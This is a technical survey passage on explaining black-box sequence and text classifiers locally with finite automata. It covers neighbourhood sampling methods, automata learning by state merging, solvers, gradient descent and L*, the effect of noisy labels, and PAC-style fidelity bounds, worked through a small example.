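Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that a surrogate should learn from samples around the nearest decision boundary, where the black box switches from one label to the other, rather than around the source. In their account, LIME draws samples for tables of numbers from across the whole data set and gives nearby ones more weight. For three inputs in different parts of a two-dimensional data set, LIME produced boundaries with similar slopes, although the real boundaries near those inputs clearly differed. Features that mattered across the data set had obscured the ones that mattered locally.

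Their alternative searches in growing spheres around the input until it finds a point with the other label. It then samples evenly in a sphere around that point and fits a linear model to the labels. They used AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance) to measure how well each surrogate separated the black box's two labels close to the input. On credit-default data, their method scored 0.85 and LIME with its default settings scored 0.67.

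Across all five data sets, the gain over default LIME ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. Laugel and colleagues claim the same range over LIME with a tuned kernel width, but their table gives 0.01 to 0.15. Moving the sample still helped in every case, though on the two-dimensional data, tuning the width helped nearly as much.

These results come from numeric data and linear surrogates, so they don't show that a DFA would benefit equally. The method is easy to adapt to sequences by widening the radius until a label changes, then sampling around the sequence where it changed. For aabab, one such sequence is babab. The ball of radius 1 around it contains babab, aabab, bbbab, baaab, babbb and babaa, three of each label.

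But five of these six begin with b, so the sample contains almost no information about what happens when the first a stays in place. Poyiadzi and colleagues similarly object that the boundary may run in several directions and one point on it may not be enough. For aabab, it would be better to sample around all three rejected sequences at distance 1.

### Neighbours that resemble real text

XPROAX, the method that exposed the "n't" fault, also starts from several points across the boundary, and it is designed to produce sentences that someone might have written. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a text into a list of numbers (here 128) and turns such lists back into text.

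1. Encode the source and a collection of 20,000 real reviews. Keep the 25 closest reviews with the opposite label as landmarks.
2. Take evenly spaced points between two random landmarks, decode them into text, and query the black box.
3. From each point that still has the opposite label, move towards the source in small steps and decode the text at each step. Somewhere along the way, the label changes.
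4. Use the closest opposite-label texts found so far as new landmarks, and repeat until no closer ones turn up.
5. Keep the same number of nearest texts for each label.

The method then fits a linear model to word counts, weighted as in LIME.

A weakness is that one neural network now helps to explain another. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced XPROB, which edits real texts by explicit rules. XPROB starts from the 80 most similar reviews with the opposite label. It puts each word it takes from the source where the word best fits its neighbouring words, measured by how often they occur together in 20,000 reviews. This may overwrite part of the review, but a penalty discourages long replacements. XPROB repeats the process on the edited reviews until there are about 400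 neighbours.

Cai and colleagues compared both methods with LIME on short product reviews from Amazon and restaurant reviews from Yelp. The black boxes were an LSTM and BERT, a transformer. Average fidelity was:

| Black box | LIME | XPROAX | XPROB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, BERT | 0.867 | 0.937 | 0.929 |
| Amazon, LSTM | 0.896 | 0.938 | 0.939 |
| Yelp, BERT | 0.882 | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| Yelp, LSTM | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.945 |

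The advantage over LIME isn't universal. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a fidelity of 0.963 for LIME on a random forest trained on the Amazon reviews, against 0.942 for the autoencoder method and 0.938 for XPROB. Neither paper specifies which sentences it used to measure fidelity. If each surrogate was scored on its own neighbours, the scores depend on how easy the classifier was to imitate on those neighbours as well as on how good the surrogate was.

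A fourth method, XSPELLS, had a fidelity of 1.000 in all four settings, but this score means little because XSPELLS fits a decision tree, and a deep enough tree can separate any sample. When Cai and colleagues edited the inputs according to its explanations, the black box's confidence in the original label fell by only 0.07 to 0.29 on average, compared with 0.58 to 0.82 for XPROB. A large DFA could similarly reach high fidelity by memorising its neighbourhood.

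The choice of text generator matters a great deal. Replacing XPROAX's autoencoder with a different type of the same size reduced its average confidence drop on the Amazon LSTM from 0.567 to 0.332. For the review "stay the hell away from this book", one of the supposed neighbours was "where s roy with the rest?". XPROB stays closer to the source, but its sentences, such as "desserts were the very bland", are only partly realistic.

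Both methods use linear surrogates that ignore word order, so none of these figures measure automata. A DFA is sensitive to word order, so if an editing method scrambles the words, the DFA could learn patterns that no real text contains.

### Realistic or exhaustive neighbours

With a small alphabet or a short list of substitutes, the analyst can instead query every sequence in the ball, whether or not it makes sense. Cai and colleagues argue against using nonsensical neighbours because these shift the explanation away from the kind of text the classifier normally handles. A sentiment classifier will label "Bob is not a carburettor boy", but that label may be unrelated to why it classified the original sentence as it did. Erratic labels on nonsense can also add states to the DFA.

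Realistic neighbours can also reveal faults in the classifier. In one of their examples, the source was a complaint about bland desserts, and a neural network labelled the generated neighbour "the sausage were very good" negative. The word "sausage" appeared fewer than 20 times in the 20,000 training reviews, and more than four times as often in negative reviews as in positive ones. The network had apparently learned to treat the word as a sign of a bad review.

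However, the method found "sausage" partly by luck. Trying every word of a 50,000-word vocabulary in that position would take 50,000 queries and find every noun with the same effect. Exhaustive queries also include inputs that a generator of realistic text is unlikely to produce, such as "25.net", which the e-mail network accepted as an address. They also leave no sequence in the neighbourhood untested. This matters because a DFA classifies every sequence, including those missing from a realistic sample, and nothing in the DFA marks those classifications as guesses.

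Realistic neighbours are better for explaining to a customer why a system rejected their complaint, because the customer wants to know what would have happened with a slightly different complaint. An auditor who expects attacks on the system needs unrealistic neighbours too, since attackers don't restrict themselves to plausible text.

Event logs often follow a short list of rules that the analyst can use to exclude impossible neighbours. Suppose a refund can never come before a payment. A DFA with three states can check this rule, and running it in parallel with the DFA for the Hamming ball gives an automaton that accepts exactly the neighbours that obey the rule. For a sequence of 20 events and radius 2, this automaton needs at most 3 × 64 = 192 states. The analyst can then query all of these neighbours, or sample them evenly if there are too many. Free text has no short list of rules,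 so the analyst has to rely on a generator or accept some nonsensical neighbours.

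## Fitting the automaton to the model's answers

No published method appears to fit an ordinary DFA to the neighbourhood of a single sequence. The closest work, *Extracting Robust Register Automata from Neural Networks over Data Sequences* (Hong and colleagues, 2025), extracts a register automaton from a network and uses it to check whether small changes to a given numeric sequence can alter the label. For sequences of symbols, the analyst has to assemble the fitting step from existing components. The experiments below tested those components on global automata or on automata trained directly on data, so none of them evaluates the local method.

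An automaton should work as the surrogate however the neighbours were made. As Cai and colleagues point out, any model that people can read may be trained on the neighbourhood once the black box has labelled it. Automata can be learned passively or actively. In passive learning, the analyst labels a sample and then looks for a DFA that fits it. In active learning, the algorithm chooses which sequences to query as it learns.

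### Passive learning

Passive learning usually starts from a prefix tree, a tree-shaped automaton with one state for every prefix in the sample. For the six sequences within Hamming distance 1 of aabab, the tree has 21 states. Three accept (those for aabab, aaaab and aabaa), three reject, and the other 15 have no label because their prefixes, such as aab, are not themselves sequences in the sample. The tree fits the sample perfectly but cannot classify any other sequence.

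State merging shrinks the tree by combining pairs of states. In *DFA Learning*, Hristodorescu (2025) explains that the combined state inherits the transitions of both, and that an accepting state cannot merge with a rejecting one. If both states have a transition on the same letter, the two states it leads to must also merge, and so on down the tree. In the example, the states for aa and ba cannot merge, because adding bab to them gives aabab, which the black box accepts, and babab, which it rejects. The states for aaa and aab can merge, because the only continuation they share in the sample is ab, and the black box accepts both aaaab and aabab. This merge is a mistake, because the black box accepts aaabb but rejects aabbb. That conflict does not appear in the sample, which excludes aaabb because it is two changes away from aabab.

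One merge can block a better one later, so the order matters. A popular heuristic called EDSM (evidence-driven state merging) scores each merge by how many matching labels it would combine, and carries out the highest-scoring one first. EDSM is fast but may produce a larger DFA than necessary.

A SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values satisfying a list of logical conditions, can find the smallest DFA instead. The analyst fixes a number of states k and requires that every prefix in the tree gets one of the k states, that the same state and letter always lead to the same next state, and that no accepted sequence ends in the same state as a rejected one. If the solver proves there is no solution, the analyst raises k by one. The first k with a solution is the smallest possible. In an efficient encoding, the number of conditions is proportional to k² times the size of the sample.

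Hristodorescu compared the two approaches on random DFAs with 9 to 13 states and roughly 130 to 270 training sequences, about as many as in a small neighbourhood. EDSM, given all the training data, averaged 80.6% accuracy on held-out sequences. The solver, given only half of the data, averaged between 93.8% and 97%, depending on how he chose the half. With a quarter of the data, its accuracy fell to between 59.9% and 68.5%. The study was small, with 25 training and test splits, and its sequences came from random walks through the DFAs. Neighbours of one source sequence resemble each other much more, so the same number of them may carry less information.

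An exact solver must reproduce every label in the sample, including erratic ones. In *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, Shvo, Li and colleagues allow errors and minimise them. Their integer-programming solver takes the prefix tree and a maximum number of states, then assigns a state to each node to minimise the total error. They also add rewards for reaching either of two states that the automaton can never leave, one accepting and one rejecting, and penalties for moves between different states. They found that these preferences helped noticeably on unseen data. Because the prefix tree compresses the problem, the solver could handle data sets of nearly 100,000 symbols.

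Shvo and colleagues trained their DFAs to be classifiers themselves rather than to imitate a black box. They wanted the DFAs to classify a sequence before it ended, so they counted errors at every prefix. For a local explanation, the analyst would count errors only on complete sequences, and could give less weight to errors on sequences farther from the source.

A third option is gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. It makes small adjustments, but a DFA's transitions can't change by small amounts. *DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) therefore starts with a probabilistic automaton, in which each pair of state and symbol has a probability for every possible next state. The program computes the probability that the automaton accepts each training sequence, compares it with the label, and adjusts the scores that determine the transition probabilities.

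The program divides the scores by a temperature τ before converting them into probabilities. Lowering τ gradually turns the probabilities into definite choices. If the scores for three next states are 2, 1 and 0, the first gets a probability of 67% at τ = 1 and 99.995% at τ = 0.1. Training begins at τ = 1 and lowers τ after every pass through the data. At the end, the program reads off the DFA and merges equivalent states with a standard algorithm. The user has to set only one number, the maximum number of states.

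DeepDFA, which uses gradient descent, did better than an exact SAT method when the target automaton had more than 20 states or when Umili and Capobianco flipped 1% of the training labels. On small targets with clean labels, the two methods performed similarly. Since a local explanation should have far fewer than 20 states, the main reason to use gradient descent here is that it tolerates wrong labels. The random targets had at most three symbols and 30 states, so it is unclear how well the method would work with the larger vocabulary of a text classifier.

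### The smallest DFA is hard to find

Gold and Angluin independently proved in 1978 that finding the smallest DFA consistent with a sample is NP-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist. An approximate answer is no easier. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, consider samples of binary strings with n bits in total. For any constant ε above zero, they prove that it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of sample:

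- samples that some DFA with n^ε states fits;
- samples that no DFA with fewer than n^(1−ε) states fits.

For a million bits and ε = 0.1, the first number is about 4 and the second about 250,000. A prefix tree with roughly n states already fits any sample, so in the worst case no fast algorithm can do much better than keeping the tree unchanged. The result holds even when the length of the strings grows only logarithmically with n.

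They also deduce that, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can take random sequences labelled by an unknown DFA and reliably return an approximately correct DFA. This result applies only to passive learners. An algorithm that can choose its own queries can do better, which is one reason to consider L*.

These theorems describe how the difficulty grows in the worst case, but a local explanation avoids most of that growth. If the alphabet is small and the analyst limits the number of states, the number of candidate DFAs is fixed, however large the sample. There are 3⁶ × 2³ = 5,832 ways to fill in a three-state DFA over two letters, and about a million for four states. A computer can try them all, and a larger sample only makes each trial longer. With 20 symbols, three states already allow about 3 × 10²⁹ possibilities, so the analyst needs a solver, but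 solvers can in practice easily handle a few hundred labels and a limit of five or ten states. If no DFA within the limit fits, the analyst can shrink the neighbourhood or accept some errors instead of raising the limit, since a larger DFA would be hard to read.

### Six labels, several automata

The smallest DFA can also be the wrong one. Within Hamming distance 1 of aabab, the black box accepts the sequences with one b (aaaab and aabaa) or two (aabab itself), and rejects those with three (babab, abbab and aabbb).

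No DFA with two states fits these labels. If b always led to the same state, aabab and babab would end in the same state, but they have different labels. If a always led to the same state, the two sequences would be in the same state after their last a, and so also after the final b. Each letter must therefore either leave both states as they are or swap them, so the final state depends only on whether the number of swaps is even or odd. The sequence aaaab has two more a's and two fewer b's than babab, so both would end in the same state, but the black box accepts aaaab and rejects babab.

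Three states are enough for the *modulo automaton*, which counts b's modulo three and ignores a's. It rejects in state 0, the start state, and accepts in the other two, so it rejects a sequence when the number of b's is a multiple of three. The *threshold automaton* needs four states because it counts b's from zero to three. It stays in the last state after the third b and rejects any sequence that reaches it.

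Both automata fit all six labels, but only the threshold automaton is right about five-letter sequences in general, because a five-letter sequence with three b's always has fewer a's than b's. The modulo automaton rejects aaaaa and accepts bbbab, while the black box does the opposite. A reader who trusted the modulo automaton would believe that replacing the b's in aabab with a's could get the sequence rejected, although each replacement increases the lead of a's over b's.

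A solver that minimizes the number of states can return the modulo automaton but never the threshold automaton. Other three-state DFAs also fit, including one that accepts a sequence when every b comes directly after an a, which is true of aabab, aaaab and aabaa and false of the three rejected sequences. Since these automata all have the same number of states, the explanation may depend on the solver's search order.

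The preferences that Shvo and colleagues use would not solve the problem here. A reward for reaching a rejecting state that the automaton never leaves separates the threshold automaton, which has such a state, from the modulo automaton, which does not. But the automaton for the rule that every b follows an a also has such a state, and reaches it earlier. The string babab breaks that rule at its first letter, while the threshold automaton rejects it only at the fifth.

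More labels solve this problem. The label of aaaaa alone rules out the modulo automaton. With labels for all 32 five-letter sequences, no three-state DFA fits, because the prefixes aaa, aab, abb and bbb all need different states. For instance, abb and bbb can't share a state because the black box accepts abbaa but rejects bbbaa. The preference for few states is therefore reasonable once the sample is rich enough. With a thin sample, an analyst can use the solver to find a second DFA that also fits, then query the black box on a sequence that the two DFAs classify differently.

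### L* step by step

L* builds this kind of questioning into the algorithm. Given correct answers to membership and equivalence queries, it finds the smallest DFA in time polynomial in the DFA's number of states (*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, 2024). Equivalence queries to a neural network are generally intractable, so the local version replaces them with a test on sequences sampled from the neighbourhood.

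*Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks as a Method for Black Box* (Mayr, 2019) applies L* with a sampled test to recurrent networks as a whole, and describes the observation table in which L* stores the answers. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix. The entry is 1 if the black box accepts the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 if it rejects it. Prefixes with the same row share a state, because no suffix tried so far distinguishes them. The upper part of the table supplies the states, and the lower part, which contains the upper prefixes extended by one letter, supplies the transitions.

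1. Put the empty sequence in the upper part and the single letters in the lower part, with the empty suffix as the only column. Fill in the entries with membership queries.
2. Check that the table is closed, meaning that every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. If one does not, move its prefix to the upper part and add that prefix's extensions below.
3. Check that the table is consistent, meaning that upper prefixes with the same row still have the same row after any one further letter. If two of them differ, add a column for the suffix that separates them. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both hold.
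4. Build a DFA with one state for each distinct row in the upper part. A state accepts if its entry under the empty suffix is 1.
5. Compare this DFA with the black box on sequences from the neighbourhood. If they disagree on one, add it and all its prefixes to the upper part and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the running example, the black box rejects the empty sequence and b but accepts a. The row for a has no match in the upper part, so a moves up, and L* queries aa and ab. The table is now closed and consistent, and the first DFA has two states and accepts every sequence that ends in a. It is wrong about the source sequence itself, so aabab and its prefixes join the upper part. This makes the table inconsistent: a and aa have the same row, but the black box rejects ab and accepts aab. L* adds a column for the suffix b, which gives this table:

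| Prefix | Part | Followed by nothing | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | upper | 0 | 0 |
| a | upper | 1 | 0 |
| aa | upper | 1 | 1 |
| aab | upper | 1 | 0 |
| aaba | upper | 1 | 1 |
| aabab | upper | 1 | 0 |
| b | lower | 0 | 0 |
| ab | lower | 0 | 0 |
| aaa | lower | 1 | 1 |
| aabb | lower | 0 | 0 |
| aabaa | lower | 1 | 1 |
| aababa | lower | 1 | 1 |
| aababb | lower | 0 | 0 |

The upper part has three distinct rows, so the second DFA has three states. They work as a counter that starts at 0, goes up with each a and down with each b, but stays between 0 and 2. The DFA accepts when the counter is above 0. It labels all six neighbours correctly, so L* stops.

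This DFA is as small as the modulo automaton and much closer to the real rule, because it tracks how many more a's than b's it has read. But for aaabb, the counter does not increase at the third a and ends at 0, so the DFA rejects a sequence that the black box accepts. The test in step 5 could not find this error because it covered only radius 1.

For a larger neighbourhood, the analyst has to sample in step 5, and the strength of the evidence from a passed test depends on the sample size. In the bachelor's thesis *Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, Zuurmond (2024) found that L* with sampled tests learned regular languages accurately from recurrent networks but struggled with context-free ones (a wider class that includes balanced parentheses), because the samples were a poor substitute for equivalence queries. Useful counterexamples are easier to find in a neighbourhood, since every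 sample is close to the sequence in question.

A finite neighbourhood also guarantees that L* stops, even though no DFA can express this black box's full language. Each counterexample stays in the table, and every later DFA labels it correctly, so L* needs at most one round per sequence in the neighbourhood.

### Queries outside the neighbourhood

L* also queries sequences outside the neighbourhood. The table above required labels for 20 different sequences, and only aabab, aabaa and aabbb are within Hamming distance 1 of the source. The others include the empty sequence and the seven-letter aababbb. For a sentence, L* would query fragments such as "Bob is not a", or the whole sentence with an extra word at the end.

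The simplest remedy is to pass these queries to the black box anyway. The labels are genuine, and in the example they steered L* away from the modulo automaton. But they also ruled out the threshold automaton, which is exact on five-letter sequences but accepts b, which the black box rejects. The DFA has to match behaviour that the analyst did not ask about, and this can require extra states. A sentiment classifier trained on complete reviews may label fragments erratically, and L* would fit the DFA to those labels too.

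L* can also need many queries. The sentence of 20 tokens with five substitutes per position has up to 120 different tokens. If all 120 are different, the table has 21 upper prefixes and 2,500 extensions below them once the source is added, so each column takes about 2,500 queries. Two columns take about as many queries as labelling the entire ball of radius 2, which has 4,851 sequences. With a large alphabet, passive learning on the whole ball may therefore need fewer queries than L*.

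A second remedy is to answer "reject" for every sequence outside the neighbourhood. The program can check whether a sequence is in the neighbourhood without querying the black box. *On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* already takes a similar approach. It applies automata learning to the sequences that a network accepts and that violate some requirement, without first building an automaton for the network alone. Replacing the violating sequences with a Hamming ball gives a DFA for the neighbours that the black box accepts.

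However, much of the DFA then describes the neighbourhood instead of the black box. In the example, it has to accept aabab, aaaab and aabaa and nothing else, which takes nine states where three were enough before. A rejection also becomes ambiguous, since it may mean that the black box rejects the sequence or that the sequence is too far from the source. A third output for "outside" would remove the ambiguity but not the extra states.

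The third remedy is to leave outside labels free, so that the DFA may either accept or reject those strings. This allows the smallest automata and limits the explanation to what the analyst asked about. However, standard L* can't work with blank entries, because it groups prefixes into states by comparing their rows. The row (1, blank) matches both (1, 0) and (1, 1), which do not match each other, so there is no unique way to form the states. Filling the blanks to get the smallest DFA is the same hard problem as finding the smallest consistent DFA, and with only six labels the modulo automaton is again one of the solutions.

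The best remedy depends on the inputs. If every short or unfinished sequence is a legitimate input, as is often true of event logs and program traces, the black box's answers are informative and L* can use them. For text, leaving the labels free and using a solver with a large sample is safer, because the DFA then doesn't depend on labels for fragments. Answering "reject" makes sense when a program will process the DFA and nobody has to read it.

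### Noisy and random answers

L* takes every answer as true, so a few wrong labels can do far more damage than their number suggests. Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, measured this on random DFAs with up to about 50 states and 20 letters. They flipped the label of each sequence with a small probability p, kept that label fixed from then on, and ran L* with sampled tests for at most 250 rounds. The sequences averaged 99 letters. For 50 DFAs, the average disagreements were:

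| Labels flipped | Learned DFA against the noisy labels | Learned DFA against the original DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.006% |

With 1% of labels flipped, L* returned a DFA that agreed with only about 87% of the noisy labels, while the original DFA agreed with 99% of them. When fewer than roughly 0.2% of labels were flipped, the learned DFA was closer to the original than the noisy labels were. Changing random letters of the input before classification, instead of flipping labels, produced a similar threshold.

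Heavy noise did less damage when sequences were shorter. With 0.5% of labels flipped, the learned DFA was about as far from the original as the noisy labels were when sequences averaged nine letters, and about seven times farther when they averaged 99. Noise may therefore do somewhat less damage in neighbourhoods of short texts than the table suggests, although nobody seems to have tested this.

The results were different when the deviations followed a rule. Khmelnitsky and colleagues gave each letter a number and made the device also accept any sequence whose numbers added up to zero or less. At every level of deviation, the learned DFA was farther from the original than the altered device was, and it was usually closer to the altered device than to the original. They conclude that L* filters out small amounts of random noise but tries to learn structured noise. They also prove that random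 flips almost certainly produce a language that no computer program could list, so the flips contain no pattern to learn.

Those experiments aimed to recover the original DFA, so learning the structured deviations counted as failure. In an explanation, learning them is desirable, because a surrogate should reproduce the black box's systematic mistakes. Random errors are still a problem, and they arise mostly when the black box is a text generator with a test on its replies. The analyst should store each label after the first query, so that the same sequence never gets two labels, and reduce the error rate before running L*. If the replies to a prompt pass the test 90% of the time, the majority of five replies gives the wrong label in 0.9% of cases, which is still well above the threshold in those experiments. With nine replies, the rate falls to 0.09%. No practical number of replies gives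 a reliable label for a prompt that passes about half the time, so it is better to leave such a prompt out of the sample.

Passive methods suit noisy answers better. A solver that minimises errors under a state limit can ignore an isolated wrong label when fitting it would take another state. DeepDFA's advantage over the exact solver on mislabelled data is further evidence for this. But an ignored label may reflect a genuine quirk of the black box, so the analyst should query the black box again on every sequence the DFA gets wrong.

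If the black box returns a probability instead of a label, the analyst can keep more information. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapted L* to language models, which return a probability for each possible next symbol. Their version treats two answers as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. In *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024) object that this does not determine the states uniquely. With a tolerance of 0.15, for example, 0.4 matches 0.5 and 0.5 matches 0.6, but 0.4 does not match 0.6, so the grouping is partly arbitrary. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine instead divide the range from 0 to 1 into fixed intervals and treat two answers as equal if their probabilities fall into the same intervals.

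For a classifier, three probability intervals might represent "reject", "unsure" and "accept", with each state of the automaton assigned one of these outputs. The boundaries still have to be chosen, and two nearly identical probabilities can fall on different sides of one. But such an automaton can show that a small change to the source sequence moves the classifier's answer to "unsure", which a DFA with only two outputs cannot show.

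## Measuring how far the automaton agrees with the model

As the modulo automaton showed, a perfect score on the training sample is weak evidence that an automaton agrees with the model across the neighbourhood. The analyst therefore has to measure agreement on other sequences from the neighbourhood.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, define fidelity in two ways. The first is the familiar share of agreements in a finite set of inputs. The second, for a distribution D, is the probability that the surrogate and the black box agree on an input z drawn from D:

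Fid(A, f) = Pr[A(z) = f(z)]

where A is the automaton and f the black box. The two definitions give the same number if D makes all neighbours equally likely. They can differ a lot if D favours sequences near the source, so a fidelity of 98% means little until the analyst states the distribution.

Fidelity is different from accuracy, which compares a model with the truth. Mayr trained an LSTM to imitate a known DFA, but the LSTM mislabeled 43% of the test sequences. Mayr then extracted automata that disagreed with the LSTM on less than 5% of test sequences, so their fidelity was high even though the LSTM was inaccurate.

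High fidelity to the black box doesn't determine the surrogate's accuracy. If the black box classifies 90% of sequences correctly and the surrogate agrees with it on 95%, the surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%. At the upper end, the surrogate correctly classifies some sequences that the black box gets wrong.

### How many samples a clean test needs

Suppose the automaton and the black box disagree on more than a share ε of the neighbourhood, as measured by D. A random sequence then shows agreement with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent sequences all show agreement with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. The analyst picks a small number δ and makes m large enough that

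(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ δ

An automaton that disagrees with the model on more than a fraction ε of inputs then has at most a δ chance of passing the test with no disagreements. Learning theorists call this a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, meaning that with confidence 1 − δ, the automaton disagrees with the model on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

Solving for m gives m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε). For ε = 5% and 95% confidence, the bound is 58.4, so 59 samples are enough. Raising the confidence to 99% increases this to 90. Lowering ε increases it much more. At 95% confidence, ε = 1% takes 299 samples and ε = 0.1% takes 2,995.

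The formula doesn't depend on the size of the neighbourhood, so 59 samples are enough for a ball of 4,851 sequences or of 475 billion, provided the analyst draws them independently from D. Only 16 sequences lie within Hamming distance 2 of aabab, so it is easier to check them all and get the exact fidelity.

The 95% confidence level describes the test, not the particular automaton that passed it. An automaton that disagrees with its black box on more than 5% of sequences has at most a one in 20 chance of passing.

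An automaton that disagrees with the model on a few samples can still be useful, but the same guarantee then requires a larger sample. By the binomial distribution, it requires 93 samples if there is one disagreement and 124 if there are two. Mayr derives a simpler formula for this case, but it is very conservative. For one disagreement in 199 samples, it gives an upper limit of 4.2% on the disagreement rate, while the exact binomial limit is 2.4%.

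To estimate the disagreement rate itself, Khmelnitsky and colleagues use the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality. With at least ln(2/γ) / (2α²) samples, the observed rate is within α of the true one with confidence 1 − γ. For α = γ = 5%, this takes 738 samples. All of these calculations require the analyst to fix the sample size in advance, because sampling until the score looks good will eventually produce a good score by luck.

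### Why repeated tests need growing samples

L* has this problem because it tests every DFA it proposes and stops at the first one that passes. If all its proposals are wrong on slightly more than 5% of the neighbourhood, each has about a 4.85% chance of passing a test with 59 samples. L* then has about a 50% chance of accepting one of them within 14 rounds.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, solves this by making each test stricter than the last. The test in round i uses

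qᵢ = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

samples, rounded up. A DFA with a disagreement rate above ε then passes in round i with probability at most δ/2ⁱ. The sum δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … never exceeds δ, so the guarantee holds however many rounds L* takes.

With ε = δ = 5%, the first test needs 74 samples, and each later test needs about 14 more than the one before, reaching 199 at the tenth. Ten rounds need at most 1,366 samples in total. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) use the same schedule on models they can only query, including transformers, but their automata read trees instead of sequences.

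If the analyst limits L* to ten rounds from the start, allowing each test a tenth of δ requires fewer samples, at 104 per round. The analyst can also run L* with any test and check only the final DFA on 59 fresh samples. If that check fails, the analyst has to report the failure or count the next attempt as a second round.

### What the bound does not cover

The guarantee holds only for the distribution from which the samples were drawn. If a DFA disagrees with the model only on the 100 single-change neighbours in the ball of 4,851 sequences, it passes a test with 59 uniformly drawn samples about 29% of the time. The same DFA would almost certainly fail if the sampling distribution favoured single changes.

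The test can also miss errors on rare sequences. Zuurmond trained an LSTM to accept sequences in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order with letters scattered among them. After a misplaced digit, the extracted DFA returned to its start state instead of rejecting, so it accepted any such sequence that later contained a complete 1 to 5. This affected 24 of 8,928 test sequences, and the DFA passed a test with ε = 1%. The guarantee was correct, but an explanation based on this DFA would have been wrong about misplaced digits.

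When Zuurmond repeated the extraction 200 times, the DFA matched the intended language in 119 runs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% reportedly removed the error from every run. This is surprising, because the change adds only 161 samples to each test (the first grows from 369 to 530), which should have left the error in roughly a quarter of the runs. Zuurmond may have done few runs at 99% or changed something else in the set-up.

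A similar problem arises when one label is much more common than the other. Weiss and colleagues note that a very simple DFA may then closely approximate the network, making the two hard to distinguish by random sampling. If the black box accepts 97% of the neighbourhood, a one-state DFA that accepts everything passes a 59-sample test one time in six.

Even if a DFA satisfies a condition on every neighbour, the black box may violate it on up to a fraction ε of them.

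### Samples already used for fitting

The 59 samples have to be fresh. A learner searches through many automata for one that agrees with its training sample, so agreement on that sample is partly a result of the search. Lecture slides from VUB, a university in Brussels, state a theorem by Haussler (1988) that allows for this. If the learner chooses from a finite set H of candidates, the same guarantee holds for every candidate that fits a random sample perfectly, provided that

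m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

For the 5,832 three-state DFAs over two letters, the training sample would need 234 sequences with ε = δ = 5%. For ten states and 120 different tokens, it would need 55,461, more than ten times the 4,851 sequences in the ball. Drawing 59 new samples takes much less work.

The theorem also assumes random training samples, whereas L* chooses its own membership queries. da Silva and Yovine ran into this problem when they looked for unbalanced bracket sequences that a model accepted. Their program recorded any that came up while the learner was running. One such sequence proves that the model accepts some unbalanced sequences, but the share of unbalanced queries it accepts doesn't bound how often it accepts unbalanced sequences in general. They conclude that estimating this rate requires a sampler independent of the learner.

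Ozaki and colleagues extended the theorem to surrogates that misclassify up to k training examples. They used the extended theorem to extract decision trees, not automata, from four language models, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Each model filled a blank at the start of a sentence such as "… was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", with "she" and "he" as the two labels. Five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations gave 360 possible sentences.

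They set ε to 20% and δ to 10%, allowed 0, 5, 10 or 15 errors, and built trees with 3, 6, 10 or 18 internal nodes (the points where a tree tests a condition). The required sample size ranged from 124 to 546, and they repeated each experiment ten times. Training error always stayed below 20%, but only the trees with 18 internal nodes fitted their samples without errors for all four models. Occupation mattered most, and the most frequent rule in the trees assigned nurses to "she" (frequency 0.50), followed by the rule assigning industrialists to "he" (0.18).

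The formula contains a small mistake. For a tree with three nodes and no errors, it gives 124 samples where Haussler's theorem gives 133, because one step of the proof assumes that ε is at least ε⁰, which is 1. More seriously, up to 546 random draws came from only 360 sentences, so querying each sentence once would have given the exact fidelity without a bound. A guaranteed fidelity of 80% is also easy to reach, since a tree that always outputs "he" would achieve it for any model that outputs "he" in four sentences out of five.

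### The scores in the running example

The neighbourhoods of aabab are small enough to check in full. The table compares four automata, including the three-state counter that L* produced:

| Automaton | States | Hamming distance up to 1 | Hamming distance up to 2 | Edit distance up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "accept" | 1 | 3 of 6 | 10 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Modulo | 3 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 16 | 15 of 17 |
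| L* counter | 3 | 6 of 6 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 17 |
| Threshold | 4 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

The modulo automaton labels 12 of the 16 sequences correctly, while always answering "accept" gets 10 right. Among the ten sequences at distance exactly 2, the automaton gets six right and the constant answer gets seven. The threshold automaton labels all 16 correctly.

At edit distance 1, the threshold automaton misclassifies abab and aabb. The black box rejects both because they have two a's and two b's, but the threshold automaton accepts any sequence with fewer than three b's. The modulo automaton makes the same two mistakes, so testing on this neighbourhood can't distinguish a good rule for five-letter sequences from a bad one. The L* counter does best here, but it misclassifies baabab because it can't go below zero and therefore ignores the first b.

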